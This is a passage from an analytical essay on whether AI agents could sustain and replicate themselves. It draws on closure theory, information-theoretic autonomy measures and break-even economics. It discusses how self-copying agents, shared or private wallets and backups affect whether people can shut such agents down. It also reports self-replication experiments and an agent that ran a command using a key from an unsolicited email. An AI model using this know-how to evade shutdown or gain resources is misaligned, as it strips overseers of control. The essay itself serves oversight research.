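The agent's hardware depends only indirectly on the rent the agent pays. The hosting company can spend that money on new chips, but they must then be manufactured, delivered and installed. Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence partly to exclude loose arrangements of this kind. Their example is a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Everyone benefits, but that does not make the group a single organism.

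One agent's rent would also not noticeably affect whether a chip factory stayed open. Montévil and Mossio similarly say that an individual cell usually has a negligible effect on an organ, although together the cells make up the organ. A large enough population of agents could become a customer that the factory needed. The agents, the factory, its suppliers and their workers might then form a closed set. Stopping that set would be a very different task from shutting down a server, because it would be a large part of the economy and people would do much of the maintenance.

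Montévil and Mossio also suggest finding boundaries inside such a large system by gradually enlarging a small region of space and counting the dependencies inside it. The count rises quickly as the region takes in a cell, then levels off at the cell's edge. With two cells that rely on each other, the count rises once for each cell, and the functions they share appear as dependencies over a longer distance. A fleet of agents would probably look similar, with many dependencies within each server and a few between servers. In that case, both the copy and the fleet would be reasonable units to study.

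AI can already help design hardware. In a hobby experiment in January 2026, Claude designed a processor to run a small language model. In von Neumann's terms, the design is a description, and a self-replicating machine also needs a constructor. Turning a design into a chip takes purified silicon, a factory and machines that print circuits, and someone then has to install the chip and supply it with power. Rosen's criticism of von Neumann's scheme, as Rubin and colleagues report it, was that it confused a universal computer with a universal constructor. Whether or not that criticism is fair to von Neumann, the distinction applies to AI, because a model that could calculate every detail of a chip factory would still not have the factory.

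An analyst who only wants to know whether a process will continue could use viability theory, which Rubin and colleagues describe as a complement to closure. It identifies the states from which a system can keep going while staying within the limits it needs to survive. For the agent, one such limit might be keeping its bank balance above zero. The agent does not have to make its own chips under this approach, but the analyst needs a realistic account of when chips will be available and what they will cost.

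### Does the account admit too much?

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that theories of this kind are too liberal about what counts as a biological function. On these theories, a part has a function because it contributes to an organised system and thereby to its own persistence. One counterexample is a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak keeps itself going, but nobody would say that its function is to disable scientists. Another is panic disorder, in which each attack makes a person more anxious and so more likely to have further attacks.

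Requiring closure of constraints can exclude some of these cases. The hole in a gas leak constrains the flow of gas, but nothing in the leak makes or repairs the hole. Montévil and Mossio exclude the water cycle for a similar reason. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, but they don't act as constraints that maintain one another, and the sun and the ground shape the whole cycle from outside. The parts of a panic disorder do maintain one another, but they belong to a larger closed system, the person, and the disorder has no closure of its own.

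New counterexamples could follow each time someone tightened the definition. Some philosophers therefore defend the theory as a framework for building models, which need not sort every imaginable case into living and non-living. Like any general model, it simplifies, and they judge it by whether it helps people design experiments. Cancer researchers, for example, have used it to model how breast tissue forms in the laboratory, where they can add or remove constraints on the cells to see what each contributes.

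Software makes the objection harder to answer, because restoring a file takes almost no resources. Two short scripts on a server could each check every minute whether the other still exists and write a new copy if it does not. If something keeps deleting them one at a time, each depends directly on the other, and the pair satisfies Montévil and Mossio's conditions, with the computer as an external constraint. Yet an administrator could remove them permanently by deleting both at once.

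Closure in software is therefore weak evidence that a process is dangerous. The example still supports using the theory as a modelling tool, because a map of the dependencies would show the administrator which files to delete together. For an agent with copies on many servers, that map would be more useful than a judgement about whether the agent was autonomous.

### Could a machine become autonomous?

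Biologists and philosophers have used these ideas to argue both that AI could become dangerous by acquiring autonomy and that it is unlikely to become autonomous. In this debate, "agency" means the capacity to act for oneself, towards goals that come from within. This is much stronger than the sense in which any AI model with tools is an agent.

Hossaini argues that machine agency is a nearer danger than superintelligence, because intelligence does not by itself motivate anything to act. Only living things are known to have free agency, and evolution produced it in bacteria long before it produced much intelligence. Simple organisms can also do difficult things without reasoning. Bees can solve counting tasks by the way they fly past a pattern, and a slime mould can find solutions to a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In a 1998 experiment, a crude robot with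 a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by its limited vision and movement. Hossaini concludes that if such a machine could produce its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without being intelligent, as invasive species do.

The examples support the claim that simple systems can behave in complicated ways. But the robot did not make any part of itself, so the examples are not evidence that machines are close to reproducing, the step that would make them dangerous. Hossaini does not estimate how likely either danger is, so the claim that one is nearer is a judgement. The replication experiments with AI agents also suggest that ability matters, at least for agents that copy their own weights. In the Fudan tests, no model with fewer than 14 billion parameters succeeded.

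Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would prohibit machines from taking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to find any that do. The standards might prevent a robot from refuelling itself, but they would not affect the rented-server agent, which gets its electricity through an ordinary commercial contract.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reply to Hossaini that machines are unlikely to acquire even minimal agency of their own. They give several reasons, which do not all carry the same weight:

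- **Hardware.** An AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself and generate its own hardware, which people design. This is their strongest point, and the analysis of the rented-server agent supports it. But it shows only that AI depends on people for hardware, and people may continue to supply it.
- **Material.** In an organism, function is inseparable from the particular molecules that carry it out, whereas software can run on different machines. This is a real difference, but it often makes software harder to get rid of. Someone can restore a deleted agent from a backup, which is not possible with a dead animal.
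- **History.** Organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas people make machines. This is true of the first copy of an agent, but in Palisade's chain each later copy came from the one before.
- **Standards of success.** An organism has its own stake in whether it succeeds, because failure may kill it. It is unclear whether an AI system's success should be judged by the system or by its creator. This matters for deciding whether the system has goals of its own, but someone trying to remove it can leave the question open.

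Soto and Sonnenschein think AI could have terrible consequences and support regulation, but they attribute any such consequences entirely to the people who design and use it. This claim about responsibility could be correct even if those people had lost the ability to stop what they started.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) goes further and draws a conclusion about control. It identifies three differences between organisms and algorithms. First, organisms make themselves and so have their own goals, while people give algorithms theirs. Second, the equivalents of hardware and software in organisms make each other, while in computers the two are separate. Third, organisms live in a "large world" of vague and ambiguous problems, while an algorithm is confined to a "small world" where all problems are well defined.

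Jaeger argues that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware for its own purposes to overcome the second difference. This would require a computer architecture that supports real agency, a form of computing without a strict division between hardware and software, and much more adaptable materials. Some existing chips let software rearrange their circuits, but only within limits the manufacturer has set. Jaeger infers from these obstacles that an autonomous general AI operating independently of its prepared environment is extremely unlikely.

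The obstacles to making hardware are real, but the inference also assumes that algorithms rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. This is true in the weak sense that people built the networks and machines through which agents act. Later experiments contradict the stronger claim that a person has to take part in each action. Palisade's chain needed no human intervention once started, and the agents did not have to make hardware because they could use what already existed. Only the stronger claim would make a runaway process unlikely.

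The "small world" premise is also weaker than it was in 2023, because the AI-driven worm had to find its own way into many different machines on its test network. Jaeger could reply that the worm still operated inside a digital world that people had built. But most of what a harmful agent would need to do also takes place in that world, including bank transfers, server rentals and many attacks on infrastructure.

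### Viruses fail the test and still spread

Something can be dangerous without being autonomous, as biological viruses show. Smallpox killed people for centuries, although a virus relies on its host's ribosomes and so does not realise closure. Soto and Sonnenschein say that viruses only appear to have agency, because they cannot act by themselves even though they can replicate inside a cell.

Smallpox is also a problem for Hossaini, who cites it as an example of the harm a self-producing machine might do, but in the same paper excludes viruses from life because they cannot process energy for themselves. If smallpox is a good example, something can be extremely dangerous without the kind of agency Hossaini warns about. Zebra mussels, Hossaini's other example, do fit the argument because they are living organisms that spread as an invasive species.

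Autonomy in the biological sense is not necessary for a process to be dangerous or hard to stop, and it is not sufficient either. The bacteria in a pot of yoghurt realise closure, but they are harmless and anyone can kill them by boiling the pot.

Dependence on a host can still provide a way to intervene. People ended smallpox by vaccinating potential hosts, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The virus circulated only in humans, and the vaccine gave lasting protection. Influenza depends on host cells just as much, but it also circulates in birds and changes quickly, and people have not been able to eliminate it. Both viruses fail the closure test for the same reason, so the test could not have predicted which one people would be able to stop.

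Computers, unlike human hosts, can be switched off. This helps a lot when their owners know which machines to switch off and can manage without them, but it helps less when a process has spread to machines that hospitals or power companies need.

How quickly an intervention works depends on which constraint people stop renewing. Closing an account could stop a single agent within minutes if it has no other way to pay for a server. Refusing to make new chips would eventually stop every agent, but those already running could continue for years, and everyone else who needed chips would suffer. Soto and Sonnenschein, and Jaeger, are right that software depends on hardware it cannot make, but of the dependences in the table, this is one of the slowest to use for control and one of the most harmful to other people.

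## Measuring autonomy with information theory

To test for closure of constraints, an analyst needs a map of how a system's parts maintain one another. With information theory, the analyst can instead work from the outside, recording the states of the system and its surroundings over time and then calculating how far the system determines its own future. The result is a number, so it could in principle show that one agent is more autonomous than another.

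The basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable $S$ takes the value $s_i$ with probability $p(s_i)$, its entropy is

$$H(S) = -\sum_i p(s_i)\log_2 p(s_i).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy $H(S \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains after learning $R$. Mutual information, $I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$, is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $S$.

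### What a system's own past adds

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed measuring how much a system's past helps to predict its next state once the observer already knows the environment. Write $S_n$ for the state of the system at step $n$ and $E_n$ for the state of the environment. With one step of history, the measure is

$$A = I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n) = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_n) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_n).$$

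Suppose the system is a single bit that starts at 0 or 1 at random, and the environment is a new coin toss at every step. If the bit keeps its initial value, it scores one, because its next state is completely uncertain given the environment alone but certain once its past is also known. A bit that copies the environment scores zero, because the environment already determines its next state. A bit set by a separate coin toss at every step also scores zero, because its past doesn't help predict it.

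A two-state system can score at most one bit. Stuck switches reach this maximum if the data cover many of them, half stuck in each position. A single stuck switch scores zero because its state never varies, so its record has no entropy. A warning light that switches between on and off at every step scores one bit whether the data cover one light or many.

Bertschinger (2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. This is a serious weakness in the measure when it is applied to software, because computers store so much data that has no effect on what they do. If many machines each held a different gigabyte of random data, each would score eight billion bits of autonomy.

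According to Bertschinger and colleagues, the measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act jointly. If the system controls its environment completely, they recommend ignoring the environment and using $I(S_{n+1};S_n)$. When the system and environment influence each other, it is unclear which caused the pattern in the data. A trading agent that moves the prices it responds to would be an example.

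They also define a causal version for cases where the analyst knows how system and environment interact. It is important for questions about control. Suppose every agent in the data has an off switch that nobody has pressed. The switch never varies, so it has no effect on the ordinary score, even though pressing it would end the run. To measure its influence, an evaluator would have to press it in some runs.

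### Looking for individuals

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use the same kind of calculation to find out where an individual begins and ends. They want a method that visitors to another planet could use to pick out its life forms without knowing whether to look for cell membranes. Besides $A$, they use two other quantities:

$$A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n) \qquad\qquad nC = I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n)$$

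A high $A^*$ indicates an organism, which carries much of the information it needs within itself. A high $A$ indicates a "colonial individual", such as a community of microbes that persists through constant interaction with its surroundings. A high $nC$ means the environment drives the system, as temperature differences drive a vortex in a fluid.

The table gives all three scores, in bits, for the one-bit systems described above and one more.

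| What the bit does | $A$ | $A^*$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows its own coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes value whenever the environment is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bit in the last row gets the top score for both autonomy and being driven by its environment. Its past and its environment together determine its next state, but neither alone helps predict it. Although this is a special case for a bit, it is common for an AI agent, whose next action usually depends on both its notes and the latest message. Krakauer and colleagues try to separate such joint effects from other effects, but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to do it.

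An environment with its own memory causes a different problem. In a worked example with two binary units, Krakauer and colleagues found that a system that closely followed such an environment had a high $A^*$ but low $A$ and $nC$. An agent that only mirrored a slowly changing market might therefore look like an organism when measured by $A^*$.

The scores also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. If an agent sends its requests to a company's hosted model and the analyst treats that model as part of the environment, much of what determines the agent's next action comes from outside, and $nC$ is likely to be high. Moving the model inside the boundary makes that influence internal. Krakauer and colleagues suggest widening the boundary step by step to see whether the scores improve, but they also show that $A$ and $A^*$ can never fall as it widens. An analyst could therefore add the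 hosting company and its customers without lowering either score, as with autocatalytic sets. Krakauer and colleagues propose a penalty for size, but the choice of penalty would then determine the boundary.

Measured autonomy also depends on the choice of time step. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, says that the relevant regularities are unlikely to show up over very short or very long periods. An agent that looks autonomous from minute to minute could look entirely dependent on its customers from month to month.

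### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, connect information to survival more directly by counting it as meaningful to a system if the system needs it to continue existing. They test this by comparing what normally happens with what happens after scrambling the relationship between the system and its environment.

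They give the example of birds that hide food and remember where they put it. If someone moved the birds to random forests, their memories would be useless and more birds would die within a year. Moving rocks between fields would not change how many crumbled. Hurricanes also persist in new places if the ocean is warm and the air above it is cold.

Let $V$ be the system's viability, a measure of how far it still exists. The value of the information over a period $\tau$ is

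$$\Delta V = V(p_\tau) - V(\hat{p}_\tau),$$

where $p_\tau$ describes the system's possible states at the end of a normal period and $\hat{p}_\tau$ describes them after scrambling. The value can be negative. A bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better without the information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert then look for the smallest amount of information that preserves the system's full viability. In their simulation, food appears in one of five places, and an agent that starts in the middle knows which one, so it has $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits of information. But it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three central places, so it does not need to tell those apart, and only about 1.37 bits matter to its survival.

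In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. They added noise to the sensor that shows the direction of food and measured the forager's average lifetime. Moderate noise made almost no difference, so better sensors would not have helped the forager beyond a certain point. Above a critical noise level, it began to miss its targets and its lifetime fell sharply. That level depends only on how far the forager can sense food and how far it can reach.

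### Running the test on an agent

An evaluator could try this on the rented-server agent in a sandbox with simulated customers and hosting companies. The information to disturb might include server prices, task offers, the agent's bank balance and its notes from earlier sessions. The agent might notice gibberish, so it would be better to swap in the same kind of record from a different run, which would be realistic but wrong for the current one.

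The evaluator should scramble one source at a time, then combinations. If the notes also contain the bank balance, for example, scrambling either source alone might have no effect.

Survival needs a definition too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use low entropy, because a living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts. This would suit an agent badly, because a crashed server with an intact disk also has low entropy. They also mention an alternative, the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states. For the agent, that might mean having at least one working copy with its bills paid after 30 days, without help from the testers. If the agent starts with a month's rent, the test has to run longer, or even an agent that learns nothing will pass.

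The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect the evaluator wants to detect. If scrambling cuts survival from 80% to 60%, about 80 normal runs and 80 scrambled ones would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 of each. Sowinski and colleagues used 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels, or two million in total, which was feasible because their forager was a very simple program.

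*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what such tests would cost for an AI agent. The researchers ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and counted an exhausted budget as death. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. At that rate, 160 runs of 30 days would cost $72,000, and two million would cost $900 million. An evaluator could therefore afford to test a few important sources of information, but not to trace the whole curve as Sowinski and colleagues did.

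The test measures how much an agent's survival depends on what it knows, so a low score would not mean that the agent was about to fail. In the forager model, food can be so plentiful that the forager becomes practically immortal even if its sensor gives random directions. An OpenLife agent whose sponsor guaranteed it a generous allowance might likewise survive while misunderstanding its environment.

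A high score could help people control the agent. If scrambling server prices reliably caused it to run out of money, people might be able to stop it by feeding it false prices. One OpenLife agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. However, the agents responded to such incidents by recording how much they trusted each contact, so feeding them false information might not work for long.

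### Pauses, backups and copies

An organism has to keep working to stay alive, and it usually cannot return from death. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, the chance that a dead agent recovers in any one step is about $10^{-34}$. Software does not decay in this way, so someone can pause an AI agent, leave its files on a disk for a year, and resume it where it stopped.

This makes viability hard to define. If it means keeping the same structure, a paused agent is perfectly viable while doing nothing, like the rock. If it means running, the agent dies whenever someone pauses it and comes back to life when it resumes. The review *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes viability as emerging from a system's own dynamics, without anyone imposing it. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the measure, and it is hard to see how to avoid that choice with software.

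The OpenLife agents restart all the time. The underlying language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the software rebuilds each agent from text files, several of which the agent wrote itself. An agent "dies" when its budget runs out, but the files remain, so someone could presumably restart it by adding money.

Suppose an agent fails every ten days on average and is restored from a backup after nine failures out of ten. It will run for an average of 100 days before it stops for good. If people do all the restoring, the agent's own efforts account for only the first ten days. An evaluator should therefore measure survival with outside restoration switched off, and record separately whether the agent can restore itself. Backups can also spoil the scrambling test, because an agent that restores its old notes undoes the scrambling.

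Saved states let evaluators start a normal run and a scrambled run from exactly the same point, which biologists cannot do with birds.

Exact copies are a further problem because they contain the same information, so measuring their contents cannot tell them apart. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proposes changing one copy and seeing whether the change reaches the other. The proposal is about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed rules, but the idea carries over to agents. In this sense, two servers belong to one individual if a new note on one soon affects what the agent does on the other, and are separate if it never does. A backup would count as a separate branch as soon as it is made, because later changes to the running agent do not reach it.

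The OpenLife agents faced a practical version of this problem and developed a protocol for it. The group must agree that an agent's host machine has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. For a group of copies, the group's survival may matter more than which copy is the original.

### Measurements on robots and software

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, applied the 2008 measure and many others to small neural networks that had evolved to steer simulated agents through a navigation task. The agents' past and their sensor readings completely determined what they did next, so the second term in the formula for $A$ was zero. The score was therefore the uncertainty about what an agent would do next for someone who could see only its sensors. Such an agent can raise its score by being harder to predict, whether or not that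 helps it to survive. Albantakis points out that scores calculated from observed behaviour depend on the task and on how well the data cover it, so they are not fixed properties of the agent.

Language-model agents have far more possible states than these small networks. If an analyst describes an agent with ten yes-or-no features and its environment with ten more, estimating $A$ requires the probabilities of about a billion combinations of past state, environment and next state. With five features each, there are still 32,768 combinations. The six OpenLife agents together produced about 70,000 turns in twelve weeks, or roughly two for each of those 32,768 combinations.

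With so few observations, the same logs could give an agent a high score or a score of zero, depending on how detailed the descriptions of the agent and its environment are. If the agent is described in such detail that no state ever recurs, its past appears to predict its future perfectly, and the score is likely to be too high. If the environment is also described in that much detail, it appears to predict everything, and the score falls to zero.

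Some researchers have tried simpler calculations. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) uses regression to measure how much a variable's past improves predictions of its future over those made from the environment's past alone. This takes less data, but it still gives high scores for memory rather than self-maintenance. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies Krakauer and colleagues' idea to simulated ecosystems, where the state of each species is just its population, but an agent's state has no such obvious summary.

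*The Natural Connectivity of Autonomous Systems* (Battle, 2020) counts loops in a robot's behaviour instead of using information theory. Battle simulated ELSIE, a light-seeking robot from the late 1940s that could recharge its own battery, and represented its behaviour as a network of states such as exploring, avoiding obstacles and recharging. Networks with more ways of returning to the same state produced more robust behaviour. Counting loops comes closer to measuring self-maintenance, because the robot has to return to its charger to keep running, but Battle notes that the method quickly becomes unmanageable for more complicated robots.

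Masumori and colleagues measured the individuality of six language-model agents by testing how easily a program could tell their writing apart. The agents' self-directed output became more distinct between early April and mid-May, then levelled off, while what they wrote to one another remained hard to tell apart. The measure reflects differences in what the agents write about, so an agent could score well and still depend entirely on its allowance.

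*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Earlier studies of empowerment needed a complete and noise-free record of a simple world, such as a grid or a puzzle, but this one works from descriptions in ordinary language. That makes it more practical for evaluators than the measures of autonomy, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can sustain itself. An agent with an administrator's password could have great influence over a company's computers and still be unable to pay for its own server.

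## Resource self-sufficiency: can a process pay for its own upkeep?

An organism stays alive through metabolism, the chemistry by which it takes in energy and uses it to maintain itself. The nearest equivalent for software is upkeep, which means obtaining the electricity, hardware and services it needs to keep running. Upkeep is easier to measure than informational autonomy because most of it is billed.

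### Kauffman's work cycle

Stuart Kauffman, who proposed autocatalytic sets, later added energy to his account by defining an "autonomous agent". Hossaini combines two versions of the definition to describe an autocatalytic system that can reproduce and can capture energy to run its metabolism, which consists of one or more thermodynamic work cycles. A bacterium is an example. This use of "agent" is unrelated to its use for AI models that use tools.

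In thermodynamics, work is energy transferred in an organised way, as when expanding steam pushes a piston. A work cycle is a series of steps that does work and then returns the machinery to its starting state. A steam engine completes a cycle with every stroke and return of the piston. A cannon does work when it fires, but the cycle is incomplete until someone reloads it. A bacterium uses energy from food to charge molecules of ATP, which it uses for building and repair and then recharges. Some of what it builds is the machinery for capturing energy, so the cycle helps to maintain itself.

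An agent on a rented server buys energy captured by a power company's turbines instead of capturing its own. The agent's own cycle is financial. It works, gets paid, pays for the server and works again.

Treating money as energy hides several differences between them. If the server draws one kilowatt and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $3 of electricity a day. Most of a $40 daily bill would therefore go on hardware, buildings, staff and the hosting company's profit, any of which could change in price while the energy stayed the same. An agent can also use its money only if a seller accepts it as a customer, whereas glucose feeds any bacterium that can digest it. And a cell cannot use energy before obtaining it, but an agent can run at a loss for weeks if its host sends the bill at the end of the month.

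### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is a process's income divided by its running cost over the same period:

$$b = \frac{\text{income}}{\text{running cost}}.$$

If $b$ is below 1, the process depends on savings, credit or somebody else's money. Qu and colleagues use the same threshold for the stage at which an agent becomes self-funding. They count the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

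The cost of failed work is easy to overlook. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that buy data with a client's money, counts the full cost of a failed payment task, including data fees and inference. Agents paid twice for the same data in 52 of the 108 encounters in which a seller asked them to.

Suppose the rented-server agent earns $50 a day and costs $40 a day to run. Its ratio of income to running cost is 1.25, and its surplus is $10 a day. If a new copy costs $200 to set up, the agent needs 20 days of surplus to pay for one.

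Suppose the agent finds no work for a week. The server still costs $280. An agent with no reserves cannot pay for even the first day, so a host that requires payment in advance will switch it off. Saving $280 takes 28 days, longer than saving the $200 for a copy. An agent that copies itself whenever it has $200 will therefore never have enough to survive a week without income, despite its healthy ratio.

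The agent can also run out of money even if its average income covers its costs. If it loses one week's income in every five, it earns and spends $1,400 over 35 days, giving a ratio of 1. It could continue indefinitely if it started with $280, but with no reserves it would stop on the first day if the week without income came first. An evaluator should therefore record the agent's reserves and the longest gap in its income alongside the ratio.

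### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues call an AI system that covers its own costs a "self-sovereign agent". They define it as a persistent system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. An evaluator could measure some of its four properties more easily than others.

| Property | What it requires | Possible measurement |
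|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Performing tasks without real-time human oversight | Hours of human help per week |
| Resource autonomy | Obtaining enough resources without a fixed human sponsor | Break-even ratio, leaving out sponsors' money |
| Persistence | Moving or copying itself so that no single party can easily shut it down | Whether it recovers after each host or account closes in turn |
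| Adaptive capability | Changing its methods to maintain performance as conditions change | Income before and after the loss of its main source of work |

Resource autonomy is the easiest to quantify. Adaptive capability is harder because the result depends on which changes the tester chooses, and an agent that copes when one marketplace closes may fail when another does. Persistence means both continuing to run and being hard to stop. A persistent process is difficult for one party to shut down, but not necessarily for several acting together.

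Control also depends on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share a wallet with their developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. The developer cannot stop copies with their own wallets this way. In a mixed arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet but passes part of its surplus to the developer. If the developer took half of the rented-server agent's surplus, the agent would need 40 days instead of 20 to afford a copy, but it could still pay its rent.

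### Shops run by AI

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler. The shop lost money. Claude did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, let customers talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

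The second phase, described in Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Adding another AI agent as its manager helped less, because the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

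These results show that an agent can buy and sell at a profit, at least when its customers work for the company that made it. They are not enough to calculate a break-even ratio, because Anthropic does not mention the cost of running the models. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of difficult situations with customers.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses and published more of the costs. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by the company's co-founder, gives figures for a Claude-run shop in San Francisco. From 4 March to 22 June 2026, the shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales and used $15,744 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. That is about $31 in tokens for an average sale of $34, which leaves almost nothing for stock, rent or wages.

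The shop's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612 over the same period. If sales were its only income, its costs were about $50,600, or $66,300 if Andon Labs paid for the tokens separately. The ratio of sales to costs was therefore between 0.26 and 0.34, though these costs may include one-time opening expenses, which are not running costs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that only $60,000 was left by September and that revenue was far below token costs. The staff's wages also do not depend on the shop doing well, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

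The company's café in Stockholm has also struggled. While Google's Gemini ran it, the café took in $9,000 and spent $15,000 with suppliers, a revenue-to-spending ratio of 0.6 before rent, wages or tokens. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of more than $21,000, although much of the money had gone on setting up. Results improved modestly after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over, but the publicity around the opening had passed by then, so the comparison is unreliable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, token costs matched or exceeded revenue.

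A café needs premises and baristas, so its losses are a poor guide to an agent that works entirely online. Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations are a closer comparison. One negotiated $250 for an advertising slot, but Petersson found that income was spent almost immediately, partly on new songs. A station that spends this way has little money saved for a week without advertisers.

### Simulated businesses

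Simulations let researchers repeat the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs benchmark in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, set prices, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench 2 record in the summer of 2026 with a final balance of $11,182. According to TechFeed, each run starts with $500, so the profit was about $29 a day. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, puts the charge to agents at $100 per million output tokens, or $6,000 to $10,000 for a typical run. If so, the best agents pay a substantial bill for their own computing and still make a profit, which the real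 shops have not done.

However, the simulated customers may be easier to find than real ones. Earnings also fell when agents competed. TechFeed reports that in the competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400. That was a single round, but it gives evaluators a reason not to assume that a thousand copies would each earn as much as the first.

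### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether an agent could earn money by selling its work online. It is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, collected mostly from professionals on Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The projects originally cost $633 on average, with a median of $200.

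The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose to 15.8% less than a year later. It also gives each agent's spending limit per project, which allows a rough estimate of the break-even ratio. The table shows this ratio as the success rate times the price of a project, divided by the spending limit.

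| Model | Success rate | Spending limit | Ratio at the average price | Ratio at the median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Actual ratios could be higher, because the researchers set the limits so that most projects would finish below them. But the average price depends heavily on a few large commissions, and the calculation assumes that agents succeed on those as often as on small ones. Claude Fable 5 is the most capable of the three on these figures, but it may be further from covering its costs than Claude Opus 4.8 because it costs more to run. Newer models may have changed that order.

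An agent could improve its ratio by accepting only work it can do. Qu and colleagues point out that it needs to be profitable only in a narrow field. If Fable 5 could identify its successful projects in advance, it would earn $633 on average at a cost of at most $150. But it would have to judge its own work well, which AI systems still do poorly. An automated judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, almost three times the rate that human evaluators found.

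The benchmark also supplies the brief, the files and the professional software, so the agent never has to find a client or persuade one to pay. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate whole professions. A real freelancer who failed five out of six commissions would soon have trouble getting more work.

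Reports of agents earning money in the open market are mostly anecdotal. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, which would not cover the rented-server agent's $40 bill. In the twelve-week OpenLife experiment, none of the six agents earned enough to continue without an allowance.

### Earned, given or stolen

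A single income figure can combine payments for work, gifts and stolen money. All three pay for servers and so help a process continue, but they depend on different people and call for different interventions.

Suppose an admirer donates $15 of the rented-server agent's daily $50. Its total ratio is still 1.25, but its ratio from earned income alone is $35/40$, or about 0.88. If the admirer loses interest and stops giving, the agent will shut down unless it finds other work before its savings run out. If all $50 comes from hundreds of customers instead, no single customer can shut it down by leaving.

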